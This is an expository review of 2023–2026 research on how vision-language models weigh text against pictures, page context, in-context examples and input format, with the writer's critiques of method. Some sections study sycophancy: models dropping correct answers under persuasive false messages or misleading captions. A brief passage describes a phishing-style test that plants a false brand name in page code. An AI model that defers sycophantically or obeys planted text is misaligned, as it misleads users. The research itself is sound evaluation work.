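$$\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

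If 60 of 100 answers match the text, 20 match the picture and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. Answers are compared with the model's own reading of the picture, so the ratio is meaningful even when that reading is wrong.

With corrupted text and everyday photographs, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a ratio of 85.5%, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%. GPT-4o had a ratio of 27.1%, and its accuracy fell by about 8 points. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 9.6% and lost no accuracy. Input order also mattered for Phi-3.5, a small open model, which followed the text more often when the text came before the picture.

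Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, presented the false text as an objection in a conversation. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly, so that difficulty alone couldn't explain a later mistake. They chose a plausible wrong option for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Pro argue for it in four styles: plain insistence, a logical-sounding argument, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal. For a photograph of a bird in flight, the logical-sounding argument was that the bird must be perched because its wings were folded and there was no motion blur.

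After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its answers and GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3%. The most damaging style of message depended on the model, which a single score per model would hide. GPT-4o scored 26.4% after plain insistence but at least 79.6% after each of the other styles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.3% after insistence and 10.5% after the logical argument.

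Persuasion can also reduce a model's confidence in the correct answer without lowering its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions on which InternVL3-8B kept the correct answer through four rounds of persuasion. The model gave that answer a probability above 99% on 84.9% of these questions at the start and 38.8% at the end.

Two features of the design may inflate the average fall. Zhang and colleagues turned extended reasoning off, and models that normally use it might resist misinformation better with it on. The scores also start at 100%, so they can only go down, whatever the second message contains. A neutral message such as "please check again" would show how many answers change without misinformation, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

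### Altered pictures with true and false text

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, used pictures chosen to contradict prior knowledge, which neither experiment above did, and added text that was true, false or irrelevant. They studied "multimodal contextual sycophancy", their name for cases where outside text overrides what the picture shows. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user's stated belief, but here the text could also be a caption or a retrieved passage.

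The 998 cases consist of 499 computer-generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each odd picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer the picture supports, and the accompanying sentences. The false sentence describes the normal version of the scene, so it agrees with prior knowledge and contradicts the picture. Whenever text was present, the standard prompt included an instruction to give the picture priority in a conflict. The following table gives accuracy on the odd pictures, and its last column is for a staged procedure described below.

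| | No text | True text | False text | False text, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| **Qwen3-VL Thinking** | 35.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 36.1% | 38.3% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| **Qwen3-VL Instruct** | 56.2% | 60.1% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

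GPT-5.1 did worst with false text, and Lai and Huang count 92.0% of its answers as following the false sentence. But that sentence agrees with prior knowledge, so those answers could have come from either source. A model that simply followed the text would do very well in the true-text column, but GPT-5.1 scored 17.8%. Its answers on the odd pictures look more like the prior-knowledge column of the dog table than the text column. The text still had some effect on the ordinary photographs, where the false sentence contradicts both the picture and prior knowledge and cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%.

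True text lowered accuracy for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking, and raised it for the other three, though Lai and Huang don't regard the small gains for Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL Instruct as statistically stable. They call the first pattern "contaminant" and the second "scaffold". They hypothesise that the later stages of training lead some models to treat an added sentence as authoritative and rely on it before they have worked out what the picture shows, while other models may use the sentence as a clue to something they find hard to recognise. The two Qwen models share a base but show opposite effects, which fits a difference in later training.

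The hypothesis does not explain errors when the text is true, since a model that treats a true sentence as authoritative should answer correctly. Lai and Huang remark about one case that true text can still activate the prior, which would partly explain these errors. For example, a sentence about ice cream in a microwave might activate the model's prior about what microwaves normally heat.

The wording of the questions may matter more. Several of the sample questions ask what is *usually* the case. For "What food is usually heated in a microwave?", the marked answer is "ice cream", because that is what the picture shows. For a question about which colour is usually at the top of a traffic signal, the marked answer is "green", so a model that answers "red" is marked wrong even though red is usually at the top.

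This could explain the oddest result in the table, that five of the six models did better with false text than with true text. The instruction to give priority to the picture only applies when the text conflicts with it. A true sentence creates no conflict, so the model may answer the general question as worded, whereas a false one triggers the instruction and directs the model back to the picture. This would also help explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 8.6% with no text to 52.3% with false text, since the no-text prompt lacked the instruction. GPT-5.1 doesn't fit this explanation. Asking "What food is in this microwave?" instead would test the idea. Manually checking the true sentences would also help, because Lai and Huang hadn't separately verified them.

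### Looking before reading

In the staged procedure, the model describes the picture before it receives the text. First, a "witness" call to the model receives the picture and the question, and returns a description with a confidence score. An "arbiter" call then receives the question, the text and the description, but not the picture. The arbiter is instructed to favour the description if it conflicts with the text and its confidence score is above 0.7. If the score is below 0.4, or the witness reports that it can't see the relevant detail, the arbiter may rely on the text or on general knowledge.

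With false text, this raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 7.9% to 84.2%. Lai and Huang ran several partial versions to find out why.

| GPT-5.1 on odd pictures with false text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary single prompt** | 7.9% |
| **Two calls, without isolation or the rule favouring the description** | 11.8% |
| **Witness's description scored as the answer** | 49.7% |
| **Single prompt that lists visual and textual evidence separately** | 73.5% |
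| **Witness and arbiter, but the witness also sees the text** | 63.7% |
| **Full staged procedure** | 84.2% |

Hiding the text from the witness accounts for the last 20.5 points. Most of the improvement appeared while the witness could still read the text, so that part must come from the instructions or the division of work. The 11.8% for a plain two-call version suggests that the instructions matter most. The instructions also make clear that the answer should come from the picture, which the questions leave unclear. Hiding the text added between 3.5 and 8.2 points for four of the other models but lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by 5.2 points.

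The size of the problem also depends on which model writes the false text and how it is worded. GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with an ordinary prompt on 100 odd pictures whose false sentences came from GPT-4o instead of Gemini. The staged procedure raised that to 85.0%, but three of the four models in this check scored higher without it. When Gemini rewrote its sentences as vague hints ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons"), GPT-5.1 scored 39.1%, above its 26.3% with no text. The rewrites differed from the originals in length, detail and confidence, so the experiment can't show which difference made the originals so damaging.

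### Text that has nothing to do with the picture

Text can change a model's answer even when it gives no evidence for any answer. Niu and colleagues found that text-only language models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones, which they call contextual entrainment. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same happens in VLMs, using 1,500 hand-made items. In 800 items, the question is about a picture, and the tester can add text in eight conditions. The other 700 ask a question in words, and the tester can add a distracting picture in three conditions.

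The text conditions differ in how they relate to the scene and in whether they are true. Goyal and colleagues divide false statements into two kinds, which they illustrate with a picture of a doormat that reads "welcome". "The mat reads departure" is contradictory because it is false of this mat but could be true of another. "The mat reduces weight when someone steps on it" is counterfactual because it is false of every mat. Text-only tests of world knowledge don't make this distinction, since without a picture there is no particular mat to contradict.

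ENTRAP-VL counts a distractor as related if it is connected to the scene, even if it belongs to a different category from the correct answer. One item shows birds flying over the Taj Mahal and asks what the flying creatures are. Kites and drones count as related distractors because they fly, while cats and dogs count as random ones even though they are animals, like birds. The short distractors are always wrong answers, so a tester can tell when one has misled the model. ENTRAP-VL provides the materials for an experiment, but Goyal and colleagues deliberately report no model results, which leaves open whether VLMs show the effect.

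Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested four small open models on yes/no questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question with no added text, with an unrelated Wikipedia passage, and with the same kind of passage introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". The label sometimes made a large difference. On MME, a benchmark of mixed visual tasks, the bare passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and the labelled passage changed 42.0%. Most of the shifts were towards "no".

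To study the shift, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. The margin is

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

so a positive margin means "yes", a negative one means "no", and a margin near zero means the model could easily have gone the other way. Let $m_0$ be the margin without the passage and $m_c$ the margin with it. When they plotted one against the other, the points lay close to a straight line:

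$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

This is called an affine shift because the passage multiplies every margin by $a$, then adds $b$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. The line explained 90% of the variation in the margins. Three invented starting margins show the effect, with percentages that assume "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers.

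| Margin without passage | Margin with passage | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 95% → 65% | stays yes |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 73% → 38% | changes to no |
| −2.0 | −2.15 | 12% → 10% | stays no |

The new margin is zero when $m_0 = -b/a$, which here is $1.05/0.55 \approx 1.91$. According to the line, answers change only if their original margin was between 0 and 1.91, or a probability of "yes" between 50% and 87%. "Yes" answers with larger margins become less confident but stay "yes", and no answer changes from "no" to "yes". The real points scatter around the line, so the cut-off is approximate, but Wang and colleagues confirmed that changes were most common among answers with margins near zero.

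They offer a rough explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each part of the prompt contributes. The contributions must add up to a fixed total, so a passage takes some of the weight away from the picture and question. If these keep a share $\lambda$, and the passage by itself would push the margin to $m_C$, then

$$m_c \approx \lambda m_0 + (1-\lambda)m_C$$

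This is the same straight line, with $a = \lambda$ and $b = (1-\lambda)m_C$. The derivation treats a network with many layers as a single averaging step, so it shows why a line is plausible but doesn't establish that attention is the cause. The line also doesn't fit all of the results. On the benchmark GQA, LLaVA's fitted $b$ was −0.92, which allows changes only from "yes" to "no", yet the passage made "yes" 2.3 points more common.

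A shift of this kind may not show up in accuracy. If the passage narrows most margins but few were near zero to begin with, accuracy barely changes even though the model is closer to changing its answers. Testers can detect the shift only in the output probabilities.

### Is it a mistake to follow the text?

Much of this work counts any answer that departs from the picture as a failure. But users often know things that a picture can't show. If someone photographs a bowl of white crystals and writes that it contains salt, a model that still answers "sugar" because the crystals look like sugar is unhelpful.

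Prior knowledge can deserve weight for a similar reason. Suppose that one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and that a model counts legs correctly 99% of the time but otherwise mistakes four for five or five for four. If its count comes to five, the odds that the dog really has five legs are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 0.10$$

or a probability of about 9%. "Four" is the better bet. It becomes a bad one in a test made up of edited pictures, but the model has no way of knowing that unless the tester mentions it.

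Some of the results look like sensible weighing of the sources. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow whichever source they had been more certain about when given it alone. GPT-4o's preference for corrupted text was highest where its accuracy from the picture alone was lowest. The preference was 18% on scanned documents, 27% on photographs and 49% on mathematical figures, and the corresponding picture-only accuracy was 85%, 78% and 59%.

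A model that weighs its sources well should favor text more often when the text is correct. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference on photographs was nearly the same with matching text (86.3%) as with corrupted text (85.5%). Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference was higher with corrupted text (29%) than with matching text (13%), the reverse of what it should be.

A model that follows the text is more clearly wrong if it was instructed to trust the picture, and only some of the experiments include that instruction.

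| | Standard instruction about trust | Effect of changing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | None, and no competing text | Telling models to rely only on the picture helped marginally |
| Deng and colleagues | The text may contain errors | Changing "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" cut Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference from 16.8% to 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | A reminder to check the picture raised four commercial models' accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points |
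| Lai and Huang | The picture has priority in a conflict | A stronger version raised GPT-5.1 from 7.9% to 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Calling the passage possibly related usually increased the number of changed answers |

Zhang and colleagues' standard test is therefore the most open to the objection, since the models received messages from a confident user and no instruction to doubt them. But many of those messages made false claims about what the picture showed, which the models could check. Wang and colleagues' labelled passages raise a different doubt, because if a caption that might belong to the picture never mentions a dog, that is some reason to answer "no" when asked whether the picture shows one.

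The text may also be deliberately misleading. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify the brand on a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, then planted a false brand name in the code, as a phishing site might. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4% for Molmo-7B-D, an open model, but hardly changed for GPT-4o.

In practice, the best response to a conflict may be to point it out. Lai and Huang reject any general rule that a model should favor the picture, and suggest that a deployed system might flag the disagreement or ask for clarification. Their scoring gives half credit for an uncertain answer or a refusal. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice format has no option for either, so a model that detected the contradiction still had to follow one of the conflicting sources.

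## What does the surrounding page or context change?

Testers can also keep the item and the question the same and change only what surrounds them. If the question is about a table on a scanned page, they can crop the page to the table, hide everything else, move the table next to other material or divide the page in a different place. If the table stays the same size and sharpness, a change in the answer comes from the surroundings.

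A model can have good reason to change its answer when the surrounding page changes. Suppose the question is about the number 42 in a table on a web page. Removing the column heading takes away the evidence for what the number counts, so a model may fail without it even if its reasoning is sound. The type of site can also change what a question means. "Is this a good result?" may call for one answer on a sports site and another on a medical one. An advertisement beside the table provides no evidence and doesn't change the question, so a model that changes its answer because of the advertisement has a weakness.

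### Hiding the rest of the page

In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) compared several of these changes on document pages. They were studying systems that search a collection for relevant pages and pass them to a VLM. To isolate the reading step, they skipped the search and gave the model the pages that contain the answer. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open VLM from April 2026, with extended reasoning turned off. It answered 1,623 questions from SciEGQA, a benchmark of scientific documents, and 1,488 English questions from ViDoRe-v3, whose documents include industrial reports.

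Both benchmarks mark the regions of the page that hold the evidence, and Jo and colleagues used those marks to build four alternatives to the full page. The whiteout version turns everything outside the marked regions white. The crop version sends each region as a separate picture. The canvas version packs the crops from each page tightly into one picture, which changes their arrangement. The last sends the crops with a smaller copy of the full page.

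Every version used about 16,000 visual tokens, the image vectors that the language model receives. Each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the total limits how much detail reaches the model. A region that fills a tenth of the page gets about 1,600 tokens on the full page but all 16,000 as a crop, which makes it roughly three times as wide and tall. Cropping therefore changes the region's size as well as its surroundings. Whiteout changes only the surroundings, because the region keeps its pixels and its place.

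| Accuracy with 16,000 visual tokens | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Full page** | 79.98% | 55.24% |
| **Whiteout** | 82.01% | 56.05% |
| **Crops** | 81.45% | 51.55% |
| **Canvas** | 81.15% | 55.65% |
| **Small page and crops** | 83.73% | 52.62% |

Whiteout raised accuracy on SciEGQA by 2.03 points, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 3.51. On ViDoRe-v3 the gain was 0.81 points, with an interval from −1.14 to 2.69, so there may be no benefit. Jo and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for making 38 of them. If none of the changes had any effect, about two intervals would still exclude zero by chance.

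Cropping helped slightly on one benchmark and lowered the score by 3.69 points on the other. One of the ViDoRe-v3 questions suggests why. It asks for five items listed under "Verification" on a page that sets out "Product Tracing" and "Verification" in separate columns. When the model received crops or a canvas, it included "Lot-level" among the Verification items, although it belongs under Product Tracing. The canvas still contained all the right items, so the error probably came from losing the arrangement that showed which heading each item belonged to, though the canvas also changed the size and grouping of the text. The model answered correctly when the small page was added to the crops.

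In the second example, from SciEGQA, the model did lose some of the words. It had to give the number of the figure containing a certain plot (Figure 4) and the number of another figure cited in the nearby text (Figure 5). The marked regions included the plot and the paragraph but not the caption "FIG. 4", so whiteout erased it. The model then gave only Figure 5. Both versions of the prompt also included the same transcription of the marked regions, which lacked the caption too. The missing Figure 4 is therefore not evidence about the model's ability to read figures, because that number was no longer on the page.

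Surrounding text can also supply a competing answer. Another SciEGQA question asks how many economic concepts and data sources a passage lists. The introduction lists four concepts, and the abstract on the same page names three. The model answered "3" from the full page and "4" when the surrounding text was whited out. The number of tokens and the view of the introduction were the same in both cases. The marked answer is four, but a reader who sees the whole page could reasonably answer three unless the question's wording points to the introduction.

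Whiteout also reveals where the answer is, because it leaves visible only the regions that the benchmark marks as evidence. A gain could therefore come from this hint or from removing distractions. A tester could separate the two by drawing a box around the evidence and leaving the rest of the page visible. If the box helped as much as whiteout, the model's difficulty would be finding the right place, and the other text would hurt only by giving it more places to search.

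The gain from whiteout was largest when the evidence was small. On SciEGQA it was 4.49 points when the evidence filled less than 10% of the page, 2.60 points between 10% and 30%, and −0.40 points above that. ViDoRe-v3 had the same pattern with smaller differences. Distraction by the rest of the page would explain this. So would the hint that whiteout gives about where the evidence is, since small regions are harder to find. The groups may also differ in the kinds of question they contain.

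The results for the small page with crops depend on sharpness as well as context, because the page gets only 4,000 tokens. A page of that size without crops scores 77.76% on SciEGQA and 51.55% on ViDoRe-v3. Adding the crops raised those scores by 5.97 and 1.07 points. The crops therefore helped even on ViDoRe-v3, where the table seems to suggest they hurt, but they helped less than a sharper page would have.

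Sharpness generally affected accuracy more than surroundings did. When Jo and colleagues increased the full page from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on SciEGQA rose from 65.74% to 80.96%. A tester who enlarges a crop without controlling for its size could easily mistake the benefit of magnification for that of removing clutter.

Jo and colleagues also kept the pages at about 1,000 tokens and filled the rest of the budget with blank images, which contain no evidence and so should make no difference. Accuracy on SciEGQA nevertheless rose from 65.68% to 68.95% at 16,000 tokens and 69.62% at 64,000. On ViDoRe-v3 it rose from 42.94% to 43.62% and 45.43% at the same budgets. The blank images changed accuracy on SciEGQA by more than whiteout did. Differences of two or three points between page layouts are therefore hard to attribute to the content of the page.

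### Moving the page break

Dividing a page can lower accuracy even if nothing is hidden. In another test, Jo and colleagues cut each page into four equal tiles and sent the tiles without the full page. With 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 79.98% to 69.44% on SciEGQA and from 55.24% to 47.78% on ViDoRe-v3. The tiles covered the whole page in about the same detail, but the cuts would have split lines of text, tables and figures.

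In *DocSEAM*, Nguyen and Loy (2026) designed a more careful version of this test, in which only the position of the cut differs. They split every page of a document into an upper and a lower part in two ways. The structure-preserving version cuts through a wide band of white space near the middle of the page, such as the gap between two paragraphs. The structure-breaking version cuts between two rows of a table or, if the page has no table, between two lines of the same paragraph. Both versions have the same number of pages, the same pixels and the same questions.

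The test used two long-document benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc (1,082 questions) and LongDocURL (2,325 questions). The following table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM, without further training.

| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| **Original pages** | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| **Split at white space** | 53.8% | 50.7% |
| **Split inside a table or paragraph** | 52.5% | 48.4% |

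Splitting each page in two at white space lowered scores by 3.3 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 3.8 points on LongDocURL. Moving the cut into a table or paragraph lowered them by another 1.3 and 2.3 points. So most of the total loss came from doubling the number of pages, not from where the cuts fell.

The loss from splitting is harder to interpret. The model gets twice as many pictures, and a cut through white space can still separate a table from its title. Nguyen and Loy also left the questions and answers unchanged, so a question about "page 6" would refer to the wrong place. Both split versions share these problems, so comparing them is the better test of whether the position of a break matters.

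Nguyen and Loy don't give uncertainty intervals for these scores, but McNemar's test can roughly indicate whether the losses are significant. If every answer is counted as right or wrong, the 1.3-point loss on MMLongBench-Doc is a net loss of about 14 questions. That would be significant only if the model's result changed on no more than about 51 questions, or 5% of the total. The net loss on LongDocURL is about 53 questions, which would be significant unless the result changed on more than about 730, nearly a third of the total. The LongDocURL loss is therefore much more likely to be real.

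A likely cause is that a VLM's vision encoder usually handles each page separately, so it produces the vectors for the last row of a table without any information from the next page. Only the language model can connect the two pages. Nguyen and Loy tested this connection by quoting text and asking where it appeared. Qwen3.5-9B found the right page for 86.0% of quotations on a single page, but named both pages for only 50.2% of those that crossed a page break. Naming two pages is harder than naming one, so the gap may overstate the effect of the break. Asking for the pages of two separate quotations would be a fairer comparison.

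DocSEAM adds a component to the model that mixes information from neighbouring pages into each page's vectors before they reach the language model. After training with this component, the model lost 0.8 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 0.7 on LongDocURL when the cut was moved. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on the same data without the component lost 1.2 and 1.6 points, and including split pages in its training didn't help. This supports the idea that separate encoding contributes to the problem, although differences of about a point on MMLongBench-Doc are too small to be strong evidence.

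### Web pages can change the question

The text around a picture on a web page often supplies facts that the picture can't, such as the name of a bridge in a photograph. In *A Suite of Generative Tasks for Multi-Level Multimodal Webpage Understanding*, Burns, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) measured what the text and the picture each contribute. They built WikiWeb2M, a collection of about two million Wikipedia pages that keeps the text, the pictures and their positions. They then trained models to write the caption of one picture from different parts of its page.

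Including images improved captions by over 15%, although an earlier paper had claimed that images didn't help with this task. Context from the page added an average of over 3% for captions and over 4% for one-sentence section summaries.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the models they compared, so this was not a parameter-free probe. A model given the whole page during training can learn which parts are useful. The gains therefore show that the page contains information relevant to captions, but not how much of it a VLM would use without such training. The score also measures how closely a caption matches the one on Wikipedia, so a plain but accurate description such as "a stone bridge over a river" could still score badly.

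People also want to know different things about the same picture on different sites. Naik, Potts and Kreiss (2023) collected evidence of this in *Context-VQA* with accessibility in mind, since people who can't see a picture online have to rely on a description or ask about it. They paired each of 35 pictures with up to three kinds of site where it could plausibly appear, chosen from shopping, travel, social media, health, news and science magazines. Participants then wrote questions that someone with only a short description of the picture might ask.

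Shown a picture of a woman walking with a suitcase, a participant asked whether other people were with her when it appeared on a social media site, and what type of suitcase it was when it appeared on a shopping site. Across the 1,032 usable questions, travel sites drew twice as many "where" questions as average. "Who" questions were 2.8 times as common as average on social media and 1.8 times as common on news sites.

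The differences were clearer when participants had only the description. Naik and colleagues suggest that people who could see the picture had more to base their questions on and relied less on the type of site. Tests written by people who can see the picture may therefore underestimate how much the site matters to someone who can't.

Context-VQA shows only that people's questions change with the context, and it doesn't test a model. Still, the finding affects how to score an open request such as "Describe this picture." A good description might focus on the suitcase if the picture is on a shopping site, and on the woman if it is on social media. A model that gave the same description on both would be consistent but less useful. But the answer to "How many people are in the picture?" should be the same on both.

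A tester could probe a VLM by placing the same photograph, at the same size, on a shopping page and a social media page, then asking the model to describe the photograph and count the objects in it. If the description changed but the count didn't, the model would be adapting to the site while still reading the picture consistently. A change in the count would be an error unless one of the pages gave a reason to count differently.

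### Blacking out the example pictures

A picture's context can include other pictures. Testers often use in-context learning, where they put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture and a correct answer, so that the model can learn the task without training. If the model learns from the whole example, damaging the example pictures should make its answers worse.

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tried this with seven open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of LLaVA, InstructBLIP, OpenFlamingo and Idefics2. The task was to write a caption for a photograph. For each one, the researchers retrieved the most similar photographs from a large collection and added them to the prompt with captions that people had written. They then blacked out the example photographs, or removed them and kept only the captions.

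Most models wrote equally good captions when the example images were blacked out, as measured by overlap with human captions. Both versions of InstructBLIP did better with black images on two of the three benchmarks. Removing the images had more varied effects. The LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP improved, OpenFlamingo hardly changed, and the other version of InstructBLIP and the base version of Idefics2 got much worse, especially with few examples.

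Idefics2 shows why both conditions are useful. The base model did worse when the images were removed, but about as well when black rectangles replaced them, so it seems to have needed something in the image positions more than it needed the images. A tester who had only removed the images would have concluded that the model was learning from them. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that Idefics2 was trained on documents in which pictures and text alternate, and a list of captions breaks that pattern. A later version, which had been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), was less affected by the missing images.

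Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that these models don't "see" the images in the context. The way they chose the examples makes this conclusion less certain. If the new photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, the most similar photographs probably have captions about dogs and surfboards. Those captions already contain most of what the example pictures could add, so even a model that used both would lose little when the pictures were replaced with black ones. They cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues which suggested that models can use the captions of similar pictures as shortcuts.

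Captioning is also a task most of these models already know, so they don't need the example pictures to work out what to do. A stronger test would use a rule that can be learned only from the pictures. The examples might label a picture "blick" when a cup is to the left of a plate and "dax" when it is to the right. With the pictures blacked out, nobody could learn what the labels mean. A model that did equally well with and without the pictures would have to be guessing.

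LLaVA v1.5, which was trained on single pictures with accompanying text, dropped to a score of zero with eight or more examples, so blacking out the pictures couldn't lower its score any further. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, which was trained on sequences of several pictures, remained stable as the number of examples grew.

Earlier studies had similar results on a narrower range of models. According to dos Santos and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Baldassini and colleagues both tested Idefics and OpenFlamingo in 2024 and found that removing the example images lowered performance only slightly, while corrupting the example text lowered it a lot. Baldassini and colleagues also found that the models tended to copy the answer from the most recent example, even if an earlier one was more relevant. These models are old and small by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

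### Learning nicknames from a conversation

Earlier turns of a conversation can provide evidence that is missing from both the picture and the current question. For example, friends who keep discussing the same set of odd shapes soon invent names for them, and an outsider may not know which shape "the skater" is. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to test how VLMs learn from context.

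Tan and colleagues took their material from a game played by groups of people. Everyone saw the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. One player described a figure and the others tried to pick it out. Each group described all 12 figures in each of six rounds, and the descriptions became more private to the group as the game went on. The researchers gave VLMs a picture of the 12 figures labelled A to L, some earlier descriptions with the correct letters, and a new description. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct letter, so guessing would score 8.3%.

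The picture and the new description stayed fixed while the earlier turns varied in eight ways.

| Condition | Earlier turns in the prompt |
|---|---|
| **Yoked** | From the same game, in the original order |
| **Shuffled** | From the same game, in random order |
| **Backward** | From the same game, in reverse order |
| **Ablated** | From the same game, without any turns about the target figure |
| **Other-within** | From one different game |
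| **Other-across** | From a mixture of different games |
| **Random** | From a mixture of games, in random order |
| **No context** | None |

The four open models were Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 VL (32 billion), Llama 3.2 (11 billion) and Kimi VL. Without earlier turns, they did only slightly better than chance. With turns from the same game, their accuracy rose quickly to about 80%, except that Qwen 2.5 VL got much worse in later rounds, perhaps because the prompts had become long. With turns from other games, accuracy was between 30% and 50%. Those turns also show the task and describe the same figures, so most of the further gain from same-game turns must have come from the group's own names for the figures. Accuracy was also low in the ablated condition, which suggests that a model needs to have seen the group's name for the target itself, not just its names for the other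 11 figures.

The effect of order is less clear. Models generally did worse with shuffled turns than with the original order, but shuffling also changes which evidence comes first, so a nickname from the last round can appear before the longer description that explains it. Unlike people, models did better in the backward condition than in the shuffled one.

Tan and colleagues compared the models with people who had not played the original games, with about 90 to 110 people in each of the yoked, shuffled, backward and random conditions. The people did much better than the models on the first turns and improved less afterwards. In the random condition they started fairly high and stayed there. They seem to have been better at recognizing a figure from an unfamiliar description, whereas the models depended more on having seen similar descriptions.

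Some of the difference in learning comes from how the experiment was set up. The prompts gave the models the correct letter for every earlier turn, but people learned only whether their own choice was right, so after a mistake they still didn't know the answer. The prompts also included the full transcript, while people had to remember the earlier turns. The comparison on the first turns avoids both problems, so it is better evidence of a real difference between models and people.

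A model could also get better at this game without looking at the figures. If an earlier turn pairs "the skater" with the letter F, the model can answer F the next time "skater" appears. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment without the picture. All four models scored about at chance in the first round, so they had been using the picture there. In later rounds, accuracy could still rise from the text alone. Most models did worse without the picture, but Llama 3.2 usually did better. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hua and Artzi in which the images changed places each turn, so a model could not reuse an earlier answer. Those models learned little or nothing over repeated rounds.

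## Does a problem get the same answer as text and as a picture?

Testers can also keep a problem's content the same and change only its form. A VLM might receive "What is 47 × 36?" once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words. Some problems, such as a chess position given in notation, can also be drawn as diagrams. Typed words go straight to the language model, while a picture passes through the vision encoder first. A consistent model would give the same answer either way.

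In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4V the same tasks as text and as pictures and compared the results. Two benchmarks from 2024 also varied the form of their questions. MathVerse presents each mathematics problem in six versions that split the information differently between text and diagram, including one that puts the whole question in the picture. MMMU-Pro has a picture-only format, in which a screenshot or photograph shows both the question and the original figures. A low score in that format could mean that the words were hard to read, so later testers made the text as legible as they could.

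Those testers mostly used other benchmarks, and their results don't show how leading commercial models now score in either picture-only format. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro in the mirage experiments, but the questions were typed. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.95% in the picture-only format for Qwen3-VL-8B, but that is a small open model.

### Equal accuracy can hide disagreement

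Suppose a model answers 100 problems in both formats, with these invented results.

| | Right as picture | Wrong as picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right as text** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Wrong as text** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 60% in both formats, but it solved 30 problems in only one format. It solved half of those as text and half as pictures, so McNemar's statistic is zero. The answers may differ on more than 30 problems, since the model can give two different wrong answers to the same problem.

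van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, measured agreement directly. They gave 15 models each question as typed text, as a picture and in a mixed form with part of it in each. Their main measure is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer all three times, whether or not that answer is right. They also asked each model to transcribe the picture, and counted only the questions whose letters and digits it transcribed perfectly.

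One of their four tests consists of systems of linear equations that are newly generated, so no model can have seen them in training. The equations use only digits and the letters A to E, which makes them easy to read.

| | Typed | Mixed | Picture | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-Small** | 60.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 41.3% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 65.3% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 39.3% |
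| **Qwen2.5-VL-32B** | 87.2% | 87.9% | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 98.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 92.0% |

Mistral-Small's accuracy varies by only 1.3 points across the three formats, but it gave the same answer in all three on just 41.3% of the questions, so it was right in all three on at most 41.3%. It got 60.7% right when they were typed. So on at least 19.4% of the questions, it solved the typed version but got at least one other version wrong.

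Some of this disagreement may have little to do with pictures. When a model solves about 60% of problems, many of its answers are uncertain, and any small change to the prompt might alter them. The main comparison doesn't include a second typed version with a trivial change, which would show how much of the disagreement arises this way. A cap on response length could also have cut off some solutions in one format but not another.

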